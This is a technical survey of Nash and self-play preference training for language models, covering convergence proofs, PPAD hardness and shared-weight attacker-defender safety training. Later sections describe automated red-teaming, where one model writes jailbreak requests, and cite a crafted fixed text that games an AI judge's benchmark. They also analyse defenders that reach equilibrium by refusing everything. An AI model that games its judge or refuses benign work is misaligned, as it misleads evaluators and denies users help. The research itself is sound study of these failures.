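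Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, studied policies with shared parameters, which are closer to real networks. They analysed online IPO, in which the model samples two answers and training adjusts the gap between their log-probabilities. This turns out to be the self-play policy gradient with a penalty. If R is the first answer's result (½ for a win and −½ for a loss), g₁ and g₂ are the directions that make each answer more likely, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-ratios of the answers' current probabilities to their reference probabilities, the update is proportional to

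(g₁ − g₂)·[R − α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)]

Tiapkin and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence to the penalized equilibrium under three main conditions. The policy's parameters must give a useful gradient wherever the policy is exploitable, the batch size must grow during training, and α must be large enough, because the best response changes whenever the policy does. Adding a second penalty that keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself removes the minimum on α. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of the network's weights as the reference for this second penalty.

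| Method | What converges | Equilibrium | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Last iterate | Penalized game | Separate probability for each answer |
| SPPO | Average | Original game | Network can represent each ideal update |
| INPO | Last iterate | Penalized game | Exact updates, small steps |
| COMAL | Last iterate | Original game | Exact solution of each penalized game, equilibrium uses every available answer |
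| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Last iterate | Original game | Some equilibrium uses every answer |
| Online IPO | Last iterate | Penalized game | Well-behaved parameters, strong penalty, growing batches |

### One sequence of policies for both players

In the basic preference game, symmetry lets one network play both sides. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* extends this to a game where the first player gives k answers, the second gives a different number ℓ, and the user picks the best one. Let V(x,y) be the probability that the user picks one of the first player's answers when the players use policies x and y. This game is not symmetric, because the player who gives more answers has an advantage.

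If both players use the same policy x, all k + ℓ answers come from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the best when ties are broken at random. Therefore

V(x,x) = k/(k + ℓ)

for every x. Changing both copies of the policy together leaves this value the same, so

∇₁V(x,x) + ∇₂V(x,x) = 0

in every direction that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The first player wants to raise V and follows ∇₁V. The second wants to lower V and follows −∇₂V, which is the same vector. From the same start, the players therefore stay identical, and one sequence of policies is enough. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* finds a similar agreement between the players' Jacobians in preference games where the players also care about risk.

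The argument works because V(x,x) is the same for every policy. In a game like chess, the first player's advantage can depend on how both sides play, so the two gradients generally differ.

Extra answers also add damping. Differentiating the identity again shows that the symmetric part of the self-play gradient's Jacobian is ½(∇₁₁V − ∇₂₂V). With one answer each, V is linear in each player's probabilities, so this part is zero and play rotates. With k = 2 and ℓ = 1, V curves downwards in the first player's probabilities. Plain self-play with small enough steps then converges from starting points near the equilibrium, if the equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* instead proves convergence with COMAL and includes no experiments on language models.

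### Direct tests in small games

Liu and colleagues ran the main methods on their three-answer game from the starting point (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). SPPO, iterative IPO and an iterative form of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that assumes the Bradley–Terry model, all cycled. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that almost always gave a single answer. INPO converged to the equilibrium of the penalized game, while COMAL reached the equilibrium of the original game.

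Tiapkin and colleagues used a larger artificial game in which a neural network chooses an action after seeing a random matrix that sets the preferences. They measured exploitability in the penalized game over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox did best. Exploitability rose at times with every other method, including Nash-MD, online IPO and extragradient. Online DPO diverged.

### Experiments with language models

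Experiments with real language models report win rates, and the table lists the main ones. The SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization and COMAL experiments take their prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000.

| Method and model | Judge during training | Opponent in the test | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, summarization model | Learned preference model | Plain self-play | 59.2% |
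| SPPO, Mistral 7B | PairRM (0.4B parameters) | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.5% |
| SPPO, Llama 3 8B | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.8% |
| Direct Nash Optimization, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 45.3%, up from 31.7% |
| Direct Nash Optimization, Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 18.4%, up from 6.8% |
| COMAL, Qwen2 1.5B | Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | Best INPO checkpoint | 51.3% |
| Nash Prox, Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2 2B | Online IPO | 56.3% |

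The SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and are length-controlled to correct for judges' preference for long answers. With Mistral 7B, SPPO's win rate rose from 24.8% in the first round to 26.9% in the second and 28.5% in the third. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that iterative DPO reached 24.2% in its second round and fell to 22.3% in its third, while a modified version of SPPO reached 30.8%. The difference between SPPO and iterative DPO is consistent with the theory but does not test it, because SPPO's latest policy has no guarantee either.

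Some of the gains may come from bias in the judge. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o wrote example answers, rated the training data and judged the final test. They cite evidence that judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. They also ran each setting only once.

Munos and colleagues compared 14 summarization models in pairs, using PaLM 2 as the judge. The model trained by plain self-play beat the initial model 98.3% of the time and roughly tied with RLHF. But the Nash-MD model whose training opponent was closest to its current policy beat the self-play model in 59.2% of comparisons, so self-play's exploitability under this judge was at least about 0.09. A model trained only against the fixed initial model won just 21.1% of comparisons with the self-play model. The results fit a single ranking apart from a few nearly even pairs, so there is no clear cycle among these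 models. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately and caution that the experiment does not establish which is best.

Online DPO diverged in Tiapkin and colleagues' artificial game, but in their language-model experiments it beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons on Gemma. Perhaps few real prompts have strong preference cycles, or perhaps training was too short for cycling to matter. They left Nash-MD and extragradient out of these experiments because each would have taken roughly 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

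Liu and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, training Qwen2 for up to 42 rounds. Iterative IPO improved quickly at first, then fell behind as its answers grew longer. INPO began to decline after five passes through the prompts, while COMAL kept improving until the sixth. COMAL's best checkpoint beat every other method's best, but its 51.3% win rate against INPO is within the sampling error of a test with 805 prompts.

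These declines could come from cycling or overfitting. Liu and colleagues compared the checkpoints only with a fixed set of opponents, so their results cannot distinguish between the two. Win rates between all pairs of checkpoints could reveal a cycle, for example if round 20 beat round 10, round 30 beat round 20, and round 10 beat round 30. Most other experiments stop after three rounds, while a full cycle takes about 30 rounds in the three-answer game with η = 1.

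The settings used in training are also far from those in the proofs. Liu and colleagues ran one version of INPO with η = 500 and α = 1/1500, but their theorem requires η to be below about 0.0013 for that α. In the three-answer game, exact updates with η = 500 would jump from one answer to another and never settle. Real training presumably avoids this because the optimizer stops long before it reaches the exact update, so the stability of these runs is not evidence for the theorem.

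### Exploitability under an AI judge

None of these language-model experiments trained an attacker against the finished model, as researchers did with KataGo, so the models' exploitability is unknown and could be high. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and colleagues, whose program achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by ignoring the prompt and always returning the same specially crafted text.

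A penalty gives little protection against such text. At the penalized equilibrium, an opponent that always gives answer i wins at most α ln(1/ρ_i) on average, where ρ_i is the answer's probability under the reference policy. With α = 0.01, an answer with probability one in a million can win at most 0.14. For a string with probability e^(−200), the bound is 2, which has no effect because payoffs never exceed ½.

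The penalty keeps the trained model's output close to ordinary text. Without it, the exact equilibrium of a game scored by an AI judge might consist of strings the judge wrongly prefers, and a method that came closer to that equilibrium could give people worse answers.

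## 2025: proof that symmetric equilibria can be hard to find

Most convergence proofs for preference training do not cover games in which the payoff is nonlinear in the network's weights. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find a symmetric first-order equilibrium in every such game, even though this is a weaker target than a Nash equilibrium. A better update rule therefore cannot guarantee that training will find one efficiently.

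Their problem starts from an antisymmetric payoff f with smooth gradients and a bounded, convex set of parameters. The task is to find a θ in that set where

v(θ)·(x − θ) ≤ ε for every x in the set

so that no move away from θ improves the payoff by more than ε to first order. A solution always exists. Take a step from θ along the self-play gradient v(θ), then go to the nearest point of the set. This rule maps the set continuously into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some θ where it is, and that θ is a solution.

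### PPAD and the end of the line

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point without giving an efficient way to find it. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for search problems of this kind. The standard example, End-of-the-Line, has 2^N nodes joined by arrows. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and two small circuits compute which nodes come before and after it. Node 0 has an arrow out but none in. The path from node 0 can never return to a node it has visited, because that node would need a second incoming arrow (or, for node 0, a first one). The path must therefore end, and the task is to find that end or either end of any other path. Following the arrows always works, but with N = 100 it could take about 10³⁰ steps.

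PPAD contains every problem that an efficient program can translate into End-of-the-Line. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would let us solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game whose payoffs need not sum to zero is PPAD-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and researchers generally assume that none exists (PPAD ≠ P).

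Training on a single loss is easier because the loss measures progress. If the loss is smooth, a suitable gradient step lowers it by at least a fixed multiple of the gradient's squared length, which is at least a multiple of ε² while the gradient is longer than ε. If the loss is also bounded below, training therefore reaches a point where the gradient is no longer than ε within about 1/ε² steps. But Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, describe the search for a rest point in zero-sum games as purely a fixed-point problem, with no potential function that falls along the way.

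Optimizing a single loss becomes hard only when the required precision ε shrinks exponentially as the number of parameters n grows. The theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues already applies when ε = 1/nᶜ for any fixed c > 0, a precision that gradient descent on one loss reaches in polynomial time.

### Turning a general game into self-play

The proof starts from a symmetric two-player game whose payoffs need not sum to zero. A player with mixed strategy x earns xᵀRy against an opponent with strategy y, and R can be any square matrix. Split R into its symmetric part S and its antisymmetric part A, and define a new game:

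f(x,y) = ½xᵀSx − ½yᵀSy + xᵀAy

Swapping x and y flips the sign of f, so the new game is symmetric and zero-sum. Its gradient with respect to x is Sx + Ay, which at x = y = θ gives

v(θ) = (S + A)θ = Rθ

This applies the earlier construction for an arbitrary field v to a linear field. A symmetric first-order equilibrium of f is a strategy θ with (x − θ)ᵀRθ ≤ 0 for every strategy x, which means that no strategy in the original game earns more against θ than θ itself does. The symmetric first-order equilibria of f are therefore exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria of the original game, which Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng had already proved are PPAD-hard to find.

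The first two terms of f are a difference in ratings, with r(x) = ½xᵀSx, and the last term is a matrix game given by A. Each part is manageable alone, and the hardness comes from combining them. Without A, self-play increases the rating just as ordinary training decreases a loss. Without S, linear programming finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

For a small example, change rock-paper-scissors so that a win pays 1 and a loss costs 2. The rows of R are then (0, −2, 1), (1, 0, −2) and (−2, 1, 0). A is 1.5 times the usual payoff matrix, and the rating is

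r(x) = ¼(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − 1)

The only symmetric first-order equilibrium of f is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the rating curves upwards there, so self-play spirals away from it even in continuous time. It is also not a Nash equilibrium, because "always rock" beats it by ⅙. Rock has a rating of 0, the even mixture has a rating of −⅙, and the matrix-game term between them is zero. The theorem is about finding points like this one, which may be of little use to a developer.

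With three actions, the equilibrium is easy to find by hand. There are only 7 possible sets of actions it could use, and checking each one means solving a few linear equations. With 100 actions there are about 10³⁰ sets, and unless PPAD = P, no polynomial-time method works for every game. If End-of-the-Line takes exponential time, then for some constant error ε, even finding an equilibrium to within ε takes time that grows roughly as n^(log n), faster than any fixed power of n.

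### One algorithm for both players

A corollary applies to what Anagnostides and colleagues call symmetric dynamics, training methods in which "both players follow the same online algorithm". Their formal definition requires a deterministic, polynomial-time algorithm that chooses each strategy from the gradients its player has received so far. The players start from the same strategy and update simultaneously. In the game f, their strategies stay identical, so if they always reached a first-order equilibrium to within 1/nᶜ in polynomial time, they would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless PPAD = P.

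The corollary covers simultaneous gradient steps, extragradient, optimistic gradient and optimistic multiplicative weights. It does not cover players who take turns updating, but the main theorem still applies directly to a network with shared weights, because any training method produces a single θ that plays both sides. Random starting weights and sampled games would help only if a randomized algorithm could solve PPAD-complete problems efficiently, and nobody knows of one that can.

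### Separate networks face the same barrier

Two separate networks could also settle at different strategies, but a game need not have an equilibrium where the strategies differ. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where the players' strategies are almost equal at every approximate first-order equilibrium from games where they are far apart at some such equilibrium. In their proof, the payoff is the difference between the ratings of the two players' strategies, so any two rest points of the rating form an equilibrium. They build the rating from a graph. One rest point always exists, and a clearly different one exists only if the graph contains a clique (a set of nodes all joined to each other) of a given size. Finding such cliques is a classic NP-hard problem.

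The two proofs used different payoffs, so together they did not rule out an algorithm that returns whichever kind of equilibrium is easier to find in a given game. Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed this gap for zero-sum games in general by proving that finding any first-order equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even when each player's parameters can range freely over a box.

Many hardness proofs for games make one player imitate the other. This is hard to do in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore encode information in the distance between the players. At an equilibrium, either the distances give a correct solution to a hard logic puzzle, or two sets of variables that should be apart come together, and their common position solves another PPAD-hard problem.

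The games in the proof are not symmetric, but assigning the roles by coin toss makes them symmetric, and the result still holds. Suppose (x₁,x₂) and (y₁,y₂) form a first-order equilibrium of the symmetrized game, where the subscript marks the role. The parameters x₁ and y₂ affect the payoff only when x₁ plays against y₂, so they form a first-order equilibrium of the original game. An efficient algorithm for finding such equilibria in symmetric games would therefore solve the original games too, whether or not the two players share weights.

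Later papers strengthened the result in several directions:

- Quadratic payoffs are enough, as two groups proved independently: Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, and Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*. The second paper also proves PPAD-completeness for two teams of two players, where teammates share a payoff but randomize independently. Their probabilities multiply, so a team's payoff is no longer linear in its joint strategy.
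- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, dropped the assumption that PPAD ≠ P for algorithms that learn about the game only by evaluating payoffs and gradients. In the worst case, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, however much the algorithm computes in between.
- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied games with one parameter per player. A deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations there, so making ε a hundred times smaller multiplies this minimum by ten.

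### Games that stay easy

All these theorems concern worst cases. The games in the proofs encode deliberately difficult problems, and the theorems don't estimate how often similar problems occur in games that people want to play.

Equilibria of smooth games are still easy to find if each player's payoff is concave in its own parameters (it never curves upwards), whatever the opponent does. In the quadratic game f, this holds when uᵀSu ≤ 0 for every change u in the probabilities, whatever A is. Matrix games are the special case where the payoff is linear in each player's own parameters, and extragradient works for the whole class. General zero-sum games also include an intermediate class, where only one player's payoff is concave and algorithms need time polynomial in 1/ε. A symmetric game can't be in this intermediate class, because both players have the same payoff function.

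A strong enough reference penalty makes any smooth game concave, but it can move the equilibrium far from any equilibrium of the original game.

### Hidden games

A network's payoff is usually not concave in its weights. But the weights may affect the payoff only through the strategy they produce, and the game between strategies may be simple. Researchers call this a hidden game. For example, when a softmax policy plays rock-paper-scissors, the ordinary matrix game is hidden behind the softmax.

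Let x = χ(θ) be the strategy that the weights θ produce, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of χ, which describes how the strategy responds to changes in the weights. Let g(x) be the self-play gradient for a player that could adjust its strategy directly. By the chain rule, v(θ) = Jᵀg(x), so in continuous time the strategy moves at the rate

dx/dt = JJᵀg(x)

Training follows the gradient of the simple game, distorted by JJᵀ. In 2019 Emmanouil Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues showed that this distortion does not stop cycling. When the hidden game is a matrix game and each output has its own weights, continuous-time training conserves a quantity that keeps the strategies away from equilibrium, much as the replicator dynamics conserves the KL divergence.

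*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) proves that continuous-time gradient training converges under three conditions. The hidden payoff must be concave in each player's own strategy, and strictly concave for at least one player. Each component of a strategy must have its own separate group of weights. The starting point must be "safe", meaning that each component can reach its equilibrium value without getting stuck where its gradient is zero.

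One of their examples is a tiny GAN. The generator has a single weight a and produces numbers whose average square is a², while the real data have an average square of 1. The discriminator has a single weight b and earns

(1 − a²)b − ½b²

From a safe start, training converges to b = 0 and a = 1 or −1, where the generator matches the data. A start at a = 0 is unsafe because the derivative of a² is zero there, so a never moves. The discriminator then settles at b = 1 and wins ½ forever, although the value of the game is zero. Without the term −½b², the hidden game is linear in each player's output and training cycles. Flokas and colleagues recommend adding a small penalty like ½b² to hidden games that lack curvature. This is the same remedy as a fixed reference policy, applied to the network's outputs.

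The requirement of separate weights excludes the softmax, where every score affects every probability, and nearly all other networks. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, removed it by correcting the distortion:

θ ← θ + ηPv(θ), where P is the pseudo-inverse of JᵀJ

This choice makes JPJᵀ the identity matrix, so to first order the strategy moves along g(x) as if training adjusted it directly. The method requires J to have full rank, so that the weights can move the strategy in every direction, and to have singular values (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a change) that stay between two positive bounds.

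If every output is a probability, no network can meet the lower bound for all weights, because training could then raise a probability at a steady rate until it exceeded 1. For mixed strategies, the guarantee can therefore apply only while training stays in a region where the bound holds.

Sakos and colleagues tested the corrected method on small networks with fixed weights, training only the inputs. In a penalized version of matching pennies, both the corrected method and plain gradient descent reached the equilibrium, but plain gradient descent was slower. In a penalized 30-player game about whether to visit a crowded bar, which is not zero-sum, plain gradient descent never reached the equilibrium, while the corrected method converged exponentially fast.

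Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, return to ordinary gradients and train the weights of two-layer networks. They prove that players who take turns updating converge to a Nash equilibrium if the starting weights are suitable and each layer has enough units. The guarantee does not cover a single shared network, because it cannot take turns.

| Work | Hidden game | Condition on the networks | Updates | Result |
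|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2019 | Matrix game | Separate weights for each output | Continuous-time gradient | Cycles |
| Flokas and colleagues | Strictly concave for at least one player | Separate weights for each output, safe start | Continuous-time gradient | Current strategy converges |
| Sakos and colleagues | Concave, including matrix games | J has full rank and bounded singular values | Corrected gradient steps | Average strategy converges |
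| Sakos and colleagues | Strongly concave, for example through a penalty | J has full rank and bounded singular values | Corrected gradient steps | Current strategy converges |
| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Hidden convex-concave structure | Wide two-layer networks, suitable starting weights | Alternating gradient steps | Converges to a Nash equilibrium |

The full-rank condition is what separates these results from the hardness theorem. Suppose a player in the quadratic game f outputs its strategy x together with its rating s = r(x). Against an opponent with outputs (x′, s′), its payoff is

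s − s′ + xᵀAx′

This is linear in each player's outputs, so the hidden game within the PPAD-hard game is as simple as a matrix game. But the player cannot change s while holding x fixed, so J does not have full rank and the theorems of Sakos and colleagues do not apply.

Simple hidden games are everywhere, since essentially any symmetric zero-sum payoff is a sum of disc games in suitable coordinates. The important question is whether a network can move its hidden strategy in every direction, which requires at least as many weights as the strategy has independent components. A small network can meet this requirement in rock-paper-scissors, but a language model cannot if the hidden strategy is its full list of answer probabilities, because there are far more possible answers than weights.

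## 2024 to 2026: opposing roles in one set of weights

The convergence proofs for hidden games require a network that can move its strategy in every direction. When one language model plays two opposed roles, it must also change one role without changing the other. Sharing weights makes this hard because every update can change both roles.

Such training can fail in at least four ways. The gradient can be exactly zero, the two roles' gradients can partly cancel, the model can be too weak an opponent to expose its own mistakes, or training can work as intended but reach an equilibrium with no practical value. Each failure needs a different remedy, but a developer who sees only a disappointing model could easily confuse them.

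### A gradient of exactly zero

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models, samples a group of outputs and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs with positive scores more likely.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* considers a model that reads a payoff matrix and writes strategies for both players in one output. Suppose a developer samples G such outputs and scores each one twice, with reward r_k in the first role and −r_k in the second. If all 2G rewards go into one group, their average is zero and their standard deviation is

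σ = √((r₁² + … + r_G²)/G)

Output k therefore gets the scores r_k/σ and −r_k/σ. Let g_k be the direction in parameter space that makes output k more likely. Both scores multiply the same g_k, so the output contributes

(r_k/σ)·g_k − (r_k/σ)·g_k = 0

For example, two outputs with r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = −0.2 produce the rewards 0.6, −0.2, −0.6 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.447. The first output gets a score of 1.34 in one role and −1.34 in the other, so the optimizer pushes it up and down by the same amount.

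Using one output in both seats makes g₁ and g₂ equal, so the update R·g₁ − R·g₂ is zero in every batch. This happens even though the signs are correct, unlike in the mistake of crediting both seats with the same result. If training also penalizes distance from a reference policy, the weights keep moving, but only towards the reference.

The theorem applies only when the same text, written in response to the same prompt, counts in both roles. Subtracting each role's own average reward does not prevent the cancellation in this case. If the first role's rewards average m, the second role's average −m, and the scores r_k − m and −(r_k − m) still sum to zero. The cancellation disappears when each role answers its own prompt with its own text, as in most self-play between language models.

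The paper's solution was to drop the competition and reward each output once, for low exploitability. After training on games with two or three actions, the model solved an average of 37% of five-action games, up from 2%, with three training runs ranging from 14% to 58%. A game counted as solved if the best of four attempts had low exploitability.

### Separate baselines for each role

Even when the gradient is not zero, noise can ruin training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained single models to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game. For each game and role, the method keeps a running average b of past results:

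b ← αb + (1 − α)R

It then scores each game by R − b, so a player gets credit only for doing better than usual in that role.

Suppose the first player wins 90% of games, with a result of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without a baseline, the optimizer makes everything the second player wrote in 90% of games less likely, including its good moves. Subtracting a baseline of −0.8, the second player's average result, changes its losses to −0.2 and its wins to 1.8. The average squared score falls from 1 to 0.36, which removes much of the noise. A single baseline shared by both roles would not help, because the two players' results always average zero.

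Without role baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within the first 100 to 200 training steps. Its average score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

Baselines leave the average update unchanged, so they cannot have changed which points are equilibria. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradient variance. If a better estimate of the same gradient is enough to prevent the collapse, then the collapse does not show that opposed roles cannot share weights.

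However, SPIRAL's results provide little evidence about convergence. During training, the model won 51% to 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, but a network that cycles through strategies can also keep beating its recent versions. Calculating exploitability exactly would be a much stronger test, and the poker game is small enough to allow it.

### An attacker and a defender in one model

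Safety training gives the two roles very different aims. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both an attacker, which writes requests to obtain harmful answers, and a defender, which answers them. A separate classifier judges the result. The method, Self-RedTeam, normalizes scores separately for each role, as SPIRAL does. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found this critical for learning from opposite rewards.

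They prove that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium, assuming that a refusal always earns zero. A defender that refuses everything gets zero against any attacker, so the defender's equilibrium payoff cannot be negative. If some prompt gave the defender a negative reward, the attacker could gain by always sending it, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. Unsafe answers earn negative rewards, so a defender that doesn't randomize never gives one. If the defender randomizes, the argument shows only that its average reward on each prompt is at least zero.

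A similar argument applies to an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The defender then earns at least −ε on average against the current attacker, since it could refuse everything. The attacker cannot lower this by more than ε by switching to another prompt, so the defender earns at least −2ε on every prompt. On a harmful request, an unsafe answer earns −1 and every other answer earns at most zero, so the probability of an unsafe answer is at most 2ε.

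This condition is demanding because it must hold even for the worst prompt. One request that reliably produces a harmful answer gives the attacker the maximum payoff, even if almost every other attack fails. Exploitability can therefore be high even when the average attack success rate is low.

With Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam reduced the rate of harmful answers to adversarial requests in WildJailbreak, a safety benchmark, from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks reduced it to 50.5%. Both versions also received supervised training to preserve their conversational ability. Training against an attacker that shares the defender's weights can thus work better than training on a fixed set of attacks. But an automated attack method that refines its requests still succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%, so the model had not reached the equilibrium in the theorem.

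### An equilibrium that always refuses

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) objects that a defender can satisfy the theorem by refusing everything. A small game with two kinds of request shows the problem. The table gives the defender's reward.

| Defender's strategy | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only harmful requests | 0 | 1 |
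| Answer everything | −1 | 1 |

If the attacker sends only harmful requests, the first two strategies both earn zero, and no strategy earns more. The attacker cannot make either earn less than zero, so both are equilibrium strategies. Benign requests can only help the defender, so an equilibrium attacker never sends them, and the defender has no incentive in this game to answer them.

The same holds in larger games of this kind. As long as the attacker has a request on which no answer earns the defender more than zero, the value of the game is zero, and any defender that earns at least zero on every prompt is playing an equilibrium strategy. Some of these defenders are as helpful as possible and others are useless, but they all get the same payoff at equilibrium.

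Separate weights would not solve this problem, because it comes from the reward. A follow-up, *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), proves that in multi-turn conversations, constant refusal is optimal if the reward depends only on preventing harm in malicious conversations and refusing throughout is always safe. The paper proposes first finding defenders that never produce harm, then choosing the one that is most helpful to benign users in the worst case.

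The objection applies more strongly to the theorem than to Self-RedTeam as trained. Half of the attacker's starting requests were benign, the attacker received a bonus for preserving their intent, and the defender was penalized for refusing them. If half the requests in the table must be benign, refusing everything earns 0 on average and refusing only harmful requests earns ½, so constant refusal is no longer a best response. But some of the bonuses are not zero-sum, so the theorem covers only a simplified version of the game used in training.

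These changes mostly worked. After training, the three Qwen models answered 97% to 98% of WildJailbreak's benign requests, down from 99%. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8% after self-play without private reasoning before each move, but 93.6% after the full method, which included private reasoning and supervised training.

### How much the two gradients conflict

La Malfa and colleagues' second objection does concern shared weights. Let a be the gradient that improves the attacker against a frozen defender, and d the gradient that improves the defender against a frozen attacker. A shared model moves by η(a + d), so to first order its strength as an attacker against the old defender changes by

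η(‖a‖² + a·d)

With separate weights, the second term would be absent. If a·d is negative, the defender's update undoes part of the attacker's improvement. La Malfa and colleagues argue that such conflicts lead the model to a compromise where it avoids attacks it can already resist and stops discovering harder ones.

A one-parameter example shows how costly a compromise can be. Suppose the attacker plays best at 1 and the defender at −1, and the attacker's payoff is

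V(x,y) = ½(y + 1)² − ½(x − 1)²

where x is the attacker's setting and y the defender's. Two separate players would reach their best settings. A network that must use the same number θ for both roles stops at 0, where the attacker's gradient is 1 and the defender's is −1. If chance assigns the roles, no opponent with the same restriction can beat this network, because an opponent at x earns −½x² on average. But an opponent that can use 1 as attacker and −1 as defender wins ½ on average. The network is at equilibrium only among players that share its limitation.

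Role prompts let a large language model behave differently in each role, so the conflict should usually be much smaller. In the follow-up, La Malfa and colleagues measured this conflict on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using 250 harmful and 250 benign starting requests. For each game, they computed the cosine of the angle between the attacker's and the defender's gradients. A cosine of −1 would mean that the gradients point in opposite directions, and 0 that they are perpendicular.

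| Weights | Average cosine, harmful requests | Games with a negative cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both roles | −0.00998 | 66% |
| Separate for each role | −0.00012 | 53% |

The conflict with shared weights is systematic, since unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine in only about half of all games. But it is small, with about 0.9% of the two shared gradients' squared length cancelling on average when they were added. With separate weights, the cosine was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the updates could not interfere directly anyway because they changed different parameters.

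The conflict is a mild form of the exact cancellation in GRPO. If g₁ and g₂ have the same length and the cosine between them is c, then

‖R·g₁ − R·g₂‖² = 2R²‖g₁‖²(1 − c)

When one output serves both roles, c is 1 and the opposing updates cancel completely. In the follow-up, c was about 0.059 for updates that ignored rewards and simply made each role's text more likely. With opposite rewards based only on the final verdict, the cosine between the updates was −0.057, close to −c. The actual training method also gave rewards after each turn, which reduced the conflict and brought the cosine to −0.010. The size of the conflict therefore depends on how a developer assigns credit as well as on the weights.

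Training also averages gradients over many games, so conflict within one game may not carry over to the whole update. When La Malfa and colleagues compared the attacker's gradient from one game with the defender's from another, the average cosine was slightly positive, at 0.00095. A batch of N games has N pairs of gradients from the same game and N(N − 1) pairs from different games. If all gradients had the same length, the positive terms from different games would outweigh the negative terms from the same game once N reached 12, and the averaged gradients would no longer oppose each other.

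Gradient conflict therefore seems too small here to be the main problem with shared weights. But these measurements come from one model, and the shared-weights figures come from the untrained base model playing both roles. The conflict could grow during a long run of shared training.

### Whether shared weights make a weaker opponent

To keep the roles apart, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and trained two adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a frozen model. Each adapter had roughly 1% to 3% as many weights as the model. They used the same game and rewards as Self-RedTeam.

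They then tested each method's attacker against the untrained model and against the other method's defender. Each figure is the success rate over 100 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-5.4.

| Attacker | Defender | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Untrained model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Untrained model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared weights | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |
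| Separate adapters | Shared weights | 17% | 18% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that the separately trained attackers were stronger, because both methods faced the same defender. The results in the last two rows depend on both the strength of the attackers and the weakness of the defenders. With 100 requests per test, sampling error alone would not usually produce differences as large as 11 and 12 points.

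The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger attacker trains a better defender. La Malfa and colleagues compared defenders trained with shared weights and with separate adapters on seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. At 3B, separate adapters did better on all seven. At 7B, each method did better on three and they tied on one. At 14B, shared weights did better on five. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the roles apart without separate adapters, though three model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Separate adapters did not prevent unnecessary refusals. On one set of benign requests, the 7B model's compliance fell from 91.2% to 88.8% with shared weights and to 88.4% with separate adapters.

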